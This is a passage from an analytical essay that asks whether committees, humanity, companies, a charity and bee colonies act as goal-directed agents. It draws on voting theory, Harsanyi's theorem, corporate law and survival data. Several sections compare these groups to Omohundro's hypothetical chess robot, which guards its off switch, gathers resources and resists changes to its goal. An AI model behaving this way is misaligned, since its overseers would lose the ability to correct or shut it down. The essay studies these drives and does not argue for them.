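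The panel can let the votes on the premises decide the conclusion, but then it will recommend cuts that two of its three members oppose. It can let the votes on both the premises and the conclusion stand, and contradict itself. Or it can keep the conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises, for example by declaring that cuts are unaffordable. This last option is logically consistent, but a group that made a habit of it would be adjusting its beliefs to fit decisions it had already made.

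List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that turn the members' judgments into group judgments and that meet three conditions. The rule must work whatever consistent judgments the members hold, its result must not depend on which members hold which views, and two propositions with the same supporters must get the same verdict. No such rule can guarantee that the group takes a side on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

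The panel's votes are enough to prove it for three members. If the panel treats all members alike and all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter. Two members accept that warming is dangerous, two accept that cuts are affordable, and two accept that we should not cut. So whatever number of votes it requires, the panel must accept all three of these propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept that we should cut, since it has to take a side on cutting. But then it must also accept that warming is dangerous, which it doesn't.

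A group can avoid contradicting itself only by giving something up. If its members' views converge enough that the members can be lined up with the supporters of each proposition at one end and its opponents at the other, the majority agrees with the member in the middle. The group can also give someone the authority to resolve conflicts, as company directors often do. Or it can decide some propositions first and deduce the rest, though members may disagree about which should come first.

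A group can also demand larger majorities. For *k* connected propositions, it never contradicts itself if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The panel has three propositions, so it would need more than two thirds. For three people that means unanimity, and the panel would reach no view on anything. With a hundred connected propositions, the threshold is above 99%. Humanity has so many members and so many connected questions to settle that it would have almost no opinions under this rule, and that would be the main reason it was consistent.

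In a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: Two Impossibility Results Compared*, List and Pettit find that their theorem is related to Arrow's, but neither follows trivially from the other.

### Why Pettit thinks such groups have minds

Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group that votes on one matter at a time, and never asks members for their reasons, only postpones the problem of inconsistent decisions, because its decisions accumulate. A party that promises in January to reduce taxes and in June to spend more on defence will have to decide in September whether to spend less on everything else. The majority vote on that question may contradict the earlier two.

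Pettit argues that groups with a purpose generally respond by requiring the group as a whole to be consistent, even when this means overruling its members. He calls this "collectivizing reason", and thinks it makes the group an intentional subject in its own right. We can no longer find out what the group thinks by asking what most of its members think. The panel may recommend cuts that most of its members oppose, and may then stand by that recommendation in later decisions because it has to stay consistent with its own record. Pettit says the way such groups think is "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members", but he doesn't believe in a group consciousness or a spirit that exists apart from the members.

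The word "discontinuous" may suggest more independence than the argument supports. If the panel always decides the premises by majority and deduces the rest, anyone who knows the rule and all the members' votes can work out everything the panel thinks. Its view on cutting depends on the members' views about warming and costs, not their views about cutting. The argument does show that we can't always read the group's view on a proposition from the members' views on that same proposition, and that the group has to do some work of its own to stay consistent. This is a modest kind of mind, but it seems enough to satisfy List and Pettit's conditions for agency, provided the group also acts on its conclusions.

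The argument gives much less support to the idea that humanity is an agent. A global poll might find that most people think warming is dangerous, most think cuts are affordable, and most oppose cuts. Dora, Emil and Farah would have to reconcile such majorities because their panel has to issue a recommendation, but nobody has the job of reconciling humanity's. On Pettit's account, a group's mind comes from this reconciling, so the poll would have found a pattern in eight billion minds but no additional mind belonging to humanity.

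### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's procedures use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to measure one person's preference against another's. The economist John Harsanyi got a positive result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by also using people's preferences between lotteries. Suppose Ben is indifferent between the hall for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the pub and a 30% chance of the library. We can then score the pub 10 for him, the library 0, and the hall 7.

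As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem has three assumptions. Each member maximises expected utility. The group, or the observer who judges on its behalf, also maximises expected utility. And if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Here *u* is the group's utility, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' utilities, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are their weights, and *b* is a constant that does not affect any choice.

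It may seem surprising that such weak assumptions leave nothing but a sum, but the idea behind the proof is simple. Because the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, its utility can depend only on the list of members' utilities. Now take a fair coin toss between two outcomes. For each member, its utility is halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes, and the same must be true for the group. A rule that always turns halfway points into halfway points is a straight-line rule, which is to say a weighted sum. (The theorem as stated allows zero or negative weights. To make them all positive, we have to add that the group sides with any member whose preference nobody opposes.)

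The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and they can determine which option the group prefers. Suppose Greta and Hugo own a valley. They can mine it, leave it as forest, or dig a small mine and keep most of the trees. Greta's utilities for these options are 10, 0 and 6, and Hugo's are 0, 10 and 6. If we weight them equally, the small mine wins with 12 points against 10 for each of the others. If Greta counts double, the full mine wins with 20 points against 18 for the small one. If Hugo counts double, the forest wins. These three groups want different things, even though each is coherent and will never pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started.

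Equal weights don't solve this problem, because the scale on which we measure one person's utility is arbitrary. If we doubled all of Greta's numbers, she would make the same choices in every lottery, but with "equal" weights the valley would now become a mine. Before we can treat two people equally, we have to decide how much a unit on one person's scale is worth on the other's, a comparison Arrow thought made no sense.

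Philosophers mostly discuss whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers may not measure anyone's well-being. For the question of whether humanity has a goal, missing weights matter a great deal. The objection about well-being matters less, because a group could have a coherent goal that was morally worthless.

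### When members disagree about the facts

So far Greta and Hugo have agreed about what would happen under each plan. Now suppose Greta thinks there is an 80% chance that the valley will flood within ten years, and Hugo thinks there is a 20% chance. They consider a bet on the flood in which the loser gives up 10 units of utility and the winner gains 8. Each sees an 80% chance of winning, which gives an expected gain of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so both want the bet. But a group that weights them equally will lose 2 units whether or not the valley floods, so it should refuse the bet however likely it thinks a flood is.

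Unequal weights don't solve the general problem. Suppose some gambles on the flood affect only Greta. If she has any weight, the group can follow her wishes in all of these gambles only if it also puts the chance of a flood at 80%. For gambles that affect only Hugo, it would have to use 20% for the same reason. But a group that maximises expected utility has just one probability for the flood. So it must either give one of them no weight or sometimes go against a preference that nobody opposes.

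Overruling Greta and Hugo about the bet may be sensible, since they agree to it only because each thinks the other is wrong. But a group that does so needs some way of forming its own beliefs about floods, and we have already seen that voting on beliefs can cause problems. People disagree at least as much about the consequences of large policies as Greta and Hugo do about the valley, so a procedure for humanity couldn't simply add up what people want.

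### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The theorems show what could go wrong when we treat a voting group as one agent, but we can also ask how well this works in practice. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed, much as Dennett defines agency in general. Their main concern is that simple AI systems might combine into an agent that nobody intended, but the definition applies to any group.

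To define a group agent precisely, they compare a detailed model that includes every member with a simpler model that has a single agent in the group's place. The simpler model must still give the right answers when we intervene, for instance by changing what the members want. They also exclude trivial agents, because we can describe anything as maximising a utility that stays the same whatever happens, and that description predicts nothing.

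A shared goal isn't enough for collective agency on this definition. In one of their examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and neither receives anything if they differ. Their interests are identical, but if both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The players do behave as one agent if each correctly assumes that the other will adapt. So even if all of humanity wanted the same thing, it could fail to act as one agent.

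The paper's simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and suffer from the world's total. Each country sets its pollution level by some voting rule. Jørgensen and colleagues changed how much the citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes and tested it on 500 others. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

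They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, all citizens report how much they value each pollution level, the country picks the level with the highest total, and payments ensure that no citizen can gain by misreporting. In the usual version, citizens whose reports change the outcome pay the amount that everyone else loses from the change. Suppose the others together prefer low pollution by 3 units and Ivan prefers high pollution by 5. High pollution wins, and Ivan pays 3. If he preferred it by only 2, he could still win by claiming 5, but he would pay 3 for something worth 2 to him. Under median voting, a country takes the middle of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, it picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

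| Voting rule | Change in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The 95.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes each country an agent of the assumed kind by construction. The mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as the utility function the researchers gave each country. The remaining error comes from estimation. The paper calls the mechanism unrealistic and presents the exercise as a proof of concept.

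The median voting result is better evidence, because nothing in the set-up guarantees it. But the citizens vote on a single number, and each likes a level less the further it is from their favourite. Under these conditions majority preferences can't form a cycle, for much the same reason that List and Pettit's line of members avoids contradiction. The random dictator fails because each country pursues the goal of whoever it picked, and that goal changes with the next draw, so there is no stable goal to predict from.

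Even where the method works, the world in this model is a game among five agents rather than a single agent. Each of the five chooses its own pollution in response to the others. We can see how much this matters by putting made-up numbers into the paper's utility function. Suppose five identical countries each get 60*q* − 5*q*² − *Q*², where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world's total. In equilibrium each country pollutes 3 units, the total is 15, and each country's utility is −90. A single agent maximising the five countries' total utility would have each country pollute 1 unit, which would bring total pollution down to 5 and raise each country's utility to 30.

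An observer could still find a goal that fits the five countries as a single agent. Such an agent would choose a total of 15 if it counted the benefits to all five countries but the damage to only one. No country has that goal, and no procedure in the model adopts it. It fits only because each country counts only the damage to itself. This seems to be a weakness in using prediction alone as the test of agency, since the goal can perfectly predict what the five countries do even if nobody wants the result.

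### What a procedure for humanity would have to supply

A procedure that gave humanity a single goal would first have to assign a weight to each person's preferences. Existing institutions use different weights. The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote, so a citizen of Tuvalu has more than 100,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. The International Monetary Fund gives more votes to countries that contribute more money, and a global referendum would count everyone equally. If humanity includes everyone who will ever live, the procedure would also need weights and utilities for people who can't report their preferences, and the living would have to guess them.

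A voting procedure that made humanity a single agent would have to set a common scale for comparing people's preferences and choose one set of probabilities, even though people disagree about the facts. When majorities contradicted one another, someone would need the authority to decide which one prevails. States would also have to act on the result. Otherwise they would remain separate agents acting strategically toward one another, however well the procedure combined their citizens' preferences.

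No such procedure exists. Humanity can still have some preferences, because those that nobody opposes survive any choice of positive weights. Perhaps almost everyone prefers that civilization not collapse. But such agreement provides only part of a ranking, and the drives require more than that. The chess robot could work out that it would give up as many as 249 games to keep its goal intact, because it measured everything in games. To protect itself in the same way, humanity would have to know how much present comfort a given reduction in risk is worth. The answer depends on the weights and probabilities used, and nothing humanity now does picks out one answer as its own.

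## Organisations with a written purpose: companies and a charity

A company has something close to a procedure for turning its members' preferences into one goal, while humanity has no such procedure. A company's directors meet, vote, and commit thousands of employees to a plan, and this can continue after all the founders have died. A big company should therefore have a goal, and the drives that come with it, if any large group does.

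### Why a company is more than a crowd

The American philosopher Peter French argued that companies are agents because of the way they are organised. He distinguished an aggregate, which is just a collection of people, like the pedestrians on a street, from a conglomerate, which is an organisation whose identity consists of more than the identities of its members. A conglomerate has what French called an internal decision structure: an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own.

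Suppose a water company's engineers recommend a new reservoir, its accountants work out the cost, and its board approves it five votes to four. If one director had announced the reservoir at a dinner the week before, he would only have been giving his opinion. After the vote, it is the company's plan, and the four directors who opposed it are expected to help carry it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) lists three features that French thought such groups share. They have mechanisms for choosing joint action rationally, they hold members to stricter standards than the surrounding community does, and they have defined roles that give people particular powers. French also pointed out that some descriptions, such as "lost the football game", can be true only of groups. This argument is weaker, because "dispersed" can be true of a crowd and not of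 anyone in it, yet a crowd isn't an agent.

Sceptics doubt that organisation is enough. The sociologist Max Weber denied that groups can think or form intentions. David Sosa allows that a group might have a mind, but only in a derivative sense, constructed from the minds of its members. List and Pettit could accept much of Sosa's view, since their conditions require a group to have representations and motivations but allow these to come entirely from its members. A more practical objection is that an organisation chart may be a poor guide to how people really decide things. If the chief executive always settles matters with two friends before the board meets, the board's vote reflects what those three want.

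The law treats a company as a person in some respects. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue, and stand trial for crimes. This makes it convenient to talk of the company as an agent but doesn't make it one, since a shell company with no staff and no activities has the same legal personality as General Motors.

### Companies as artificial agents

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thinks that artificial agents already exist in the form of companies. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. A thermostat would meet this definition, but Kuipers adds that companies also represent knowledge and reason with it. Some of this knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the heads and skills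 of employees. Companies reason partly through set business processes, and partly when one person proposes something and others check it against the company's goals and values.

Kuipers's best example is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. Kuipers concedes that the event could be described as office politics among senior managers, but he thinks the politics was also the mechanism by which Apple decided, much as competition among neurons settles what a brain does. The example doesn't quite show that Apple was an agent, since a few managers acting for themselves could also have removed Jobs. But they had to do it through Apple's procedures, and Apple went on making and selling computers afterwards under the same contracts and debts, which supports Kuipers's view.

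Kuipers limits the claim to large, lasting organisations. He says the agency of a tiny company is effectively indistinguishable from that of its founders. He also doubts that companies are conscious, and says they have no imagination of their own and must rely on that of people like Jobs.

*The UFAI among us*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, similarly describes companies as artificial intelligences with human components. "UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI, an AI whose goals conflict with ours. The post gives the example of Joe, who works at Apple and wants more money for himself. If Joe were directing Apple towards his own goals, Apple would try to make Joe rich. Instead it tries to make Apple rich, as if it had copied Joe's wish and replaced "Joe" with "Apple". The post infers that Apple's goal is its own.

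Two replies under the post weaken this inference. One is that executives' pay suggests some people do steer companies for their own financial gain. The other is that "make money for Apple" may just mean "make money for Apple's shareholders". In that case, particular people gave Apple its goal, just as the chess robot's designers gave the robot its goal. But Apple would still have a goal, and that goal could produce drives.

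Another commenter claimed that almost all such organisations exhibit Omohundro's basic drives. Someone replied that this deserved its own article, comparing each of Omohundro's claims with how companies behave. No one in the discussion made this comparison, and companies fit some of the drives much more closely than others.

### Self-protection

Kuipers says that companies get a survival drive from Darwinian selection, because the ones that don't look after themselves disappear. He adds that a robot may or may not have such a drive. An Omohundro-style drive would have to come from the company's goal, so even if Kuipers is right, he has described a selection effect instead.

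We can separate the two by finding cases in which survival doesn't serve the goal, as with the chess club whose better-run neighbour offers to take it over. Companies often face this choice. Suppose a company is worth £100 million to its shareholders if it stays independent, and a rival offers £130 million to buy it and merge it into its own business. If the company's goal is to enrich its shareholders, it should accept, even though it will cease to exist. Or suppose a company runs an old cinema that is worth £2 million as a business, on land worth £5 million. It should close the cinema, sell the land, pay out the money and wind itself up, a process called voluntary liquidation that a company aiming only to survive would never choose.

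Boards often resist takeovers. One defence is the "poison pill", which makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a bidder's stake passes a certain size. Directors who fight off a bidder may be protecting the company, as the robot guards its off switch, or they may be protecting their own jobs. American judges have worried about the second motive. Kuipers describes how a Delaware court ruled in the Unocal case of 1985 that a board must show that a takeover threatens the company's policy or effectiveness and that its response is reasonable. In the Revlon case, the court held that once a sale has become inevitable, the board must stop protecting the company and get the highest price for the shareholders.

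*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined how long more than 25,000 publicly listed North American companies lasted between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Many companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gave a half-life (the time it takes for half of a group of companies to die) of about seven years, which was too low because it ignored the longest-lived companies. With the survivors included, three statistical methods put the half-life between ten and twelve years.

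A half-life of ten years means about 7% of companies disappear each year and one in eight is left after thirty years. Cambridge Judge Business School reports a similar half-life in Britain, where 19 of 1,513 companies survived the seventy years after 1948.

The causes of death matter more than the number of deaths. This is how Daepp and colleagues break them down, leaving out three rare causes of 0.4% each:

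| Cause | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken into private ownership | 2.8% |

Companies are bought ten times as often as they go bankrupt. Most of those bought have not failed, and Daepp and colleagues note that they often continue in some form inside the buyer. The record therefore rules out the idea that companies generally put their separate existence above everything else. It doesn't show that each sale served the shareholders or distinguish voluntary liquidations from forced ones. A company taken into private ownership also hasn't died in any ordinary sense.

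Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's chance of disappearing hardly depends on its age. A company listed for forty years is about as likely to disappear next year as one listed for ten. This weighs against the view that selection has bred a strong survival drive into companies. Suppose half of all new companies were sturdy, with a 2% chance of dying each year, and half were fragile, with a 12% chance. The overall death rate would start at 7%, but the fragile companies would die off faster, so the rate would fall to about 3% after twenty years. A roughly constant rate suggests either that companies don't differ much in how well they survive, or that changing markets weaken the sturdy ones about as fast as selection removes the fragile ones.

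Daepp and colleagues say that more companies may survive for a very long time than a constant death rate would predict. The British figures also suggest this, since a ten-year half-life would leave about 12 of the 1,513 companies after seventy years, and there were 19. But even very old companies fail. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006.

The people inside a company limit how far it will go to survive. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on an AI alignment website, gives the example of a company that arranges the murder of a rival's chief executive. The company might benefit, but the managers who planned the murder would go to prison, and most of the profit would go to other people. Omohundro's robot would both take the risk and receive the gain. The article also notes that companies sometimes behave as if they want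 to survive and sometimes as if their executives are lazy in the face of competition.

### Acquiring resources

Companies gather enormous wealth. Kuipers argues that selection favours companies that accumulate and protect it. He says they have an advantage over people because compound interest works best over many decades and a company needn't die. He adds that companies turn wealth into political influence, which they use to protect themselves from unwelcome laws.

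But companies also give a great deal of money to their shareholders, whereas the robot in Omohundro's example would not return spare money to its designers. Large American companies pay out more than a trillion dollars a year through dividends and by buying back shares from shareholders who choose to sell.

This isn't a counterexample to Omohundro if the company's final goal is to enrich its shareholders. Paying them then corresponds to playing chess, and the company keeps resources to make larger payments later. Suppose a company has £100 million in cash, its best new project would earn 4% a year, and its shareholders could earn 7% elsewhere at the same risk. After a year, investing the money would yield £104 million, while paying it out would leave the shareholders with £107 million. A company that pursues its goal will keep cash only while it has good projects, much as the robot should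 stop reprogramming itself when there are too few days left to benefit.

Many companies keep surplus cash instead of returning it to shareholders. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen attributed this to a conflict between managers and shareholders. Managers of larger companies have more power and usually more pay, so when a company has more cash than good projects, they tend to spend the surplus on poor projects and unnecessary acquisitions. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry, which had plenty of cash but too few worthwhile places to drill after the price rises of the 1970s. He thought debt could help, because managers who have promised interest to lenders can't spend that money on growth.

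According to Jensen, companies that expand without limit and never let go of cash are run by managers who serve themselves, much like the chess club's treasurer. These companies also look the most like Omohundro's robot, so an observer who sees only the balance sheet could easily mistake the company least guided by its goal for the one with the strongest drive.

Kuipers comes close to this point in a footnote, where he says that "increasing shareholder value" really means increasing the company's assets and power, and that a company has to persuade its shareholders not to cash out. However, a shareholder who sells to another investor takes nothing out of the company, although heavy selling lowers the share price and can make a takeover more likely. A company returns money to its shareholders when it pays dividends, buys back shares or liquidates, and its managers and directors usually decide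 whether it does.

### Protecting the goal

Omohundro's robot resists any change to its utility function. A company's closest equivalent is its charter, the founding document that states its purpose, but in most American charters that purpose is just to carry on any lawful business. The idea that a company exists to make money for shareholders comes mainly from the courts.

The best-known statement is from *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan case in which two shareholders sued because Henry Ford wanted to hold back dividends. As Kuipers quotes the ruling, directors may choose how to make profits, but their discretion "does not extend to a change in the end itself". This is a kind of goal protection, although here courts and shareholders protect the company's goal from its own managers.

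A 2010 Delaware case shows how odd the result can be. The founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, cared more about its culture than about profit. When eBay acquired a stake, they took steps to protect that culture, and eBay sued. The court ruled that because the founders had chosen to form a for-profit company, they had to promote its value for the stockholders. Rather like the robot, the founders had defended the goal the organisation had actually been pursuing, but the court enforced the goal it was legally supposed to have.

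In practice the legal goal is loose. Kuipers reviews the cases and concludes that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment as long as they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company that owns coastal land could justify spending on climate change. Courts also presume that directors act in the company's best interests unless somebody shows otherwise. A skilled lawyer can therefore defend a wide range of policies, so we can't predict very precisely from the goal what the company will do.

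The owners can also change the goal. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the board and the holders of a majority of the shares can amend the charter, and can make a public benefit part of the company's purpose. The robot would treat a procedure like this as a threat and try to disable it. Companies mostly don't, and Arbital says that directors and employees won't do whatever it takes to protect the company's representation of its utility function, because it doesn't have one.

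A company can change its business without changing its goal. Nokia began with a paper mill and later made rubber boots and mobile phones. If its goal was always profit, it changed only the means. We can say this with some confidence about a company because profit is a plausible goal and we can measure it. It is often harder to tell a charity's means from its ends.

### Why companies improve slowly

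Companies have the same reason to improve themselves early as the chess robot does, and many last for decades, but they do rather little self-improvement.

Arbital gives the example of internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions like whether a product will be ready by June, and the price shows how likely they collectively think it is. Very few companies have tried them. Arbital suggests this may be because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. If so, managers' wish to look competent outweighs the company's interest in accurate forecasts, and the company forecasts less well than it could.

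A company also faces a physical limit, because it does most of its thinking with human brains, which it can't redesign. It can hire cleverer people, train them and change who reports to whom. According to Arbital, attempts to go further tend to bog the whole company down in bureaucracy. *The UFAI among us* adds that companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. A commenter observes that many employees know how to do their work better but get no reward for telling anyone.

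Another commenter disagreed that companies hardly improve. He suggested that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s, with its own management methods but only the technology of the time, would rapidly outmanoeuvre its competitors. He thought the same would be true of any fifty-year gap back to the Middle Ages. This is hard to test but plausible, since modern managers know things about stock control and quality that their predecessors didn't. But much of this progress came from consultants, business schools and the copying of rivals. Because the methods spread between companies, they are better evidence that business as a whole improves than that a particular company sets out to redesign itself.

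### The charity that outlived its purpose

In January 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been paralysed by illness, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It later took the name March of Dimes, after its practice of collecting small donations from millions of people. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* quotes its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. Roosevelt put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge.

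By 1954, according to PBS, the foundation was the leading health charity in the United States and received nearly half of all donations to health charities, although tuberculosis and heart disease were bigger threats to public health. In April 1955, researchers announced the success of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the foundation had paid for. By 1962, according to Time, new American cases had fallen below 1,000 a year.

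The foundation had thousands of volunteers, an experienced staff and a famous name, but people were giving less money for polio. On 22 July 1958, O'Connor announced that it would now work to prevent birth defects. According to the charity's own history, published by the March of Dimes, he had been preparing the move for five years, so he began about two years before anyone knew that the polio vaccine worked. The foundation chose its new mission using careful study and opinion polls, according to the same history, and wanted to become a "flexible force" in public health. It later paid for genetics research and for treatment centres across the country.

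The foundation kept its organisation and gave up its goal, which is the reverse of what Omohundro's argument predicts. In 1958, an agent that cared only about beating polio in America would have been close to the position of the robot that wants 500 games, and could sensibly have prepared to finish the job and close. An agent that cared only about beating polio everywhere would have had decades of work ahead, because the disease continued in other countries. Rotary International took up that work in 1979.

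The foundation's stated mission in 1938 was about one disease, and the foundation used opinion polls to help choose the next one, which suggests that it was choosing a new goal rather than pursuing one it already had. Someone might answer that the goal was always broader, since, according to the charity's history, both missions dealt with disabilities that appear in infancy and childhood. On this reading, fighting polio was only a means, and O'Connor changed the means when it was no longer needed, as Nokia did. But we can nearly always find a broader goal afterwards that covers both the old conduct and the new. If the foundation had turned to heart disease, we could have said that its goal was health.

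The other causes of drive-like conduct fit better. O'Connor and his staff had careers at the foundation. The volunteers had friends and habits there, and probably wanted to go on being useful. The sociologist David Sills studied them for a 1957 book, and Engage Journal's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* says the foundation had to face the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done. Selection also affects which charities we hear about. A charity that achieves its purpose and closes has nobody left to write its history, so the well-known old charities will tend to be those that found something else to do.

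The change may still have been reasonable. Building an organisation that can raise money from millions of people takes years, and scrapping one while children were still being born with preventable conditions would have been wasteful. That gave donors and the public a reason to want the foundation to continue, but the reason doesn't follow from the goal of defeating polio.

### What organisations are good at

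Organisations can be very capable even if their goals are unstable. Researchers disagree about whether a group has anything like a general level of ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the members or to that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking.

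Critics questioned both findings in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and found little support for a general factor, which explained only a small part of the results on many of the tasks. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new experiments in which the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people and again found a general factor, which depended more on how the members worked together than on their individual skill. The sample was much larger, but the check wasn't independent because Woolley was involved. Findings about four strangers solving puzzles also may well not apply to a company of 100,000 people.

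Arbital offers a simpler rule, that large organisations are far better than any individual at work that can be split among many people at once, and not much better at anything else. Boeing designs airliners that no single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried in 2010 to beat the world champion at Go, a board game harder for computers than chess, it would have lost. It could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but ten thousand weaker players could have added little.

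In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against "the World", which was something like a real test. More than 50,000 people took part, with a day to vote on each move, and four young players gave them recommendations. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The World played far better than nearly any of its voters would have alone, largely because strong players analysed the position and persuaded others, but it didn't do better than the best individual.

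Even under this rule, an organisation that can design an airliner, run a hospital or put people on the Moon is more capable than any human, and much of its skill lies in finding ways to split up work that at first seems indivisible. But the drives depend on comparing possible futures, which takes strategy rather than this kind of capability. Arbital groups business strategy with Go rather than with aircraft design, and says that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. So an organisation can be superhuman at carrying out a plan to protect itself but no better than a person at seeing that it needs one.

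### Humanity without a charter

Humanity resembles these organisations most in what it does well. It is the largest group of people working on problems, and it has done best at work that can be divided, such as science and manufacturing. If strategy can't be divided as easily, we shouldn't expect eight billion people to plan for the species more wisely than a few thoughtful people could.

Humanity doesn't meet French's conditions. A board's vote becomes the company's decision because its members accept rules that make it so. Humanity has no such rules, and no offices that people can hold or be dismissed from.

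A company's reasons for closing don't apply to humanity either. A company can sell itself or pay out all its money because it exists to benefit its shareholders, who will still be there to spend the proceeds. Humanity has no shareholders outside itself. If it had a goal that concerned its own members, surviving would nearly always serve that goal, so the short lives of companies are no evidence that a unified humanity would be careless about its survival. Jensen's warning that managers may expand their companies against shareholders' interests is more relevant. The people who run states and firms could likewise expand humanity's power for reasons that have little to do with any goal humanity might have.

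We know that the March of Dimes changed its goal because we can compare the mission Roosevelt gave it in 1938 with what O'Connor announced in 1958. Humanity has no founding document that states its goal, so if it replaced one goal with another, we could easily mistake the change for a new means to the same end.

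## The honeybee colony and the world economy: two superorganisms compared

A honeybee colony can choose a new home, and usually chooses well, although it has no written purpose and no bee, not even the queen, gives orders to the rest. Biologists call the colony a *superorganism*, a society so integrated that we can describe it as a single organism. Several writers also call the world economy a superorganism, and they think it gathers energy much as a colony gathers nectar. We know a good deal about how a colony works and where its drives came from, so we can check how much of that is also true of humanity.

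### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring a crowded colony reproduces by splitting in two. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, who hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, spent decades working out how the swarm chooses its new home. He did many of his experiments on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few big trees, so the scouts had little choice but to inspect the nest boxes he put out.

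A scout that finds a good hollow flies back and performs a *waggle dance* on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site, and the length of each waggling run gives the distance. She performs more circuits of the dance for a better site. Bees that follow the dance fly out, inspect the site for themselves and, if they approve, come back and dance for it too.

Scouts also stop dancing after a while, however good the site is. According to *The neglected bee trees*, a paper on honeybees in European beech forests, this is why information about the best sites builds up in the swarm while information about poor ones disappears. If each scout performs 15 fewer dance circuits every time she returns from her site, a scout that starts with 90 circuits will perform 315 in total, and one that starts with 30 will perform 45. So a site that gets three times as many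 circuits at first gets seven times as many in total.

Two good sites could still split the scouts between them. Scouts prevent this with *stop signals*, in which one bee butts another with her head and beeps. In a 2012 paper, Seeley and his colleagues describe giving a swarm two identical boxes and marking the visitors to each with a different colour of paint. Dancers received the signals mostly from scouts that had visited the other box. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a model in which a scout that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted again. For two equally good sites, we can write it as

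rate of change of *a* = *γu* + *ρua* − *αa* − *βab*

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and *u* is the uncommitted share. The four terms stand for scouts that find the first site by themselves, scouts recruited by its dancers, scouts that lose interest, and scouts silenced by stop signals from those committed to the other site. The equation for *b* is the same with *a* and *b* swapped.

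The last term tends to widen a small lead, which is how the swarm avoids deadlock. Because *βab* is the same for both sites, both groups lose the same number of scouts, which is a larger share of the smaller group. Suppose 60 scouts favour one site and 30 favour the other, and stop signals free 6 from each group. If dancers recruit all 12 again in proportion to the groups' original sizes, 8 join the larger group and 4 join the smaller, which makes the split 62 to 28.

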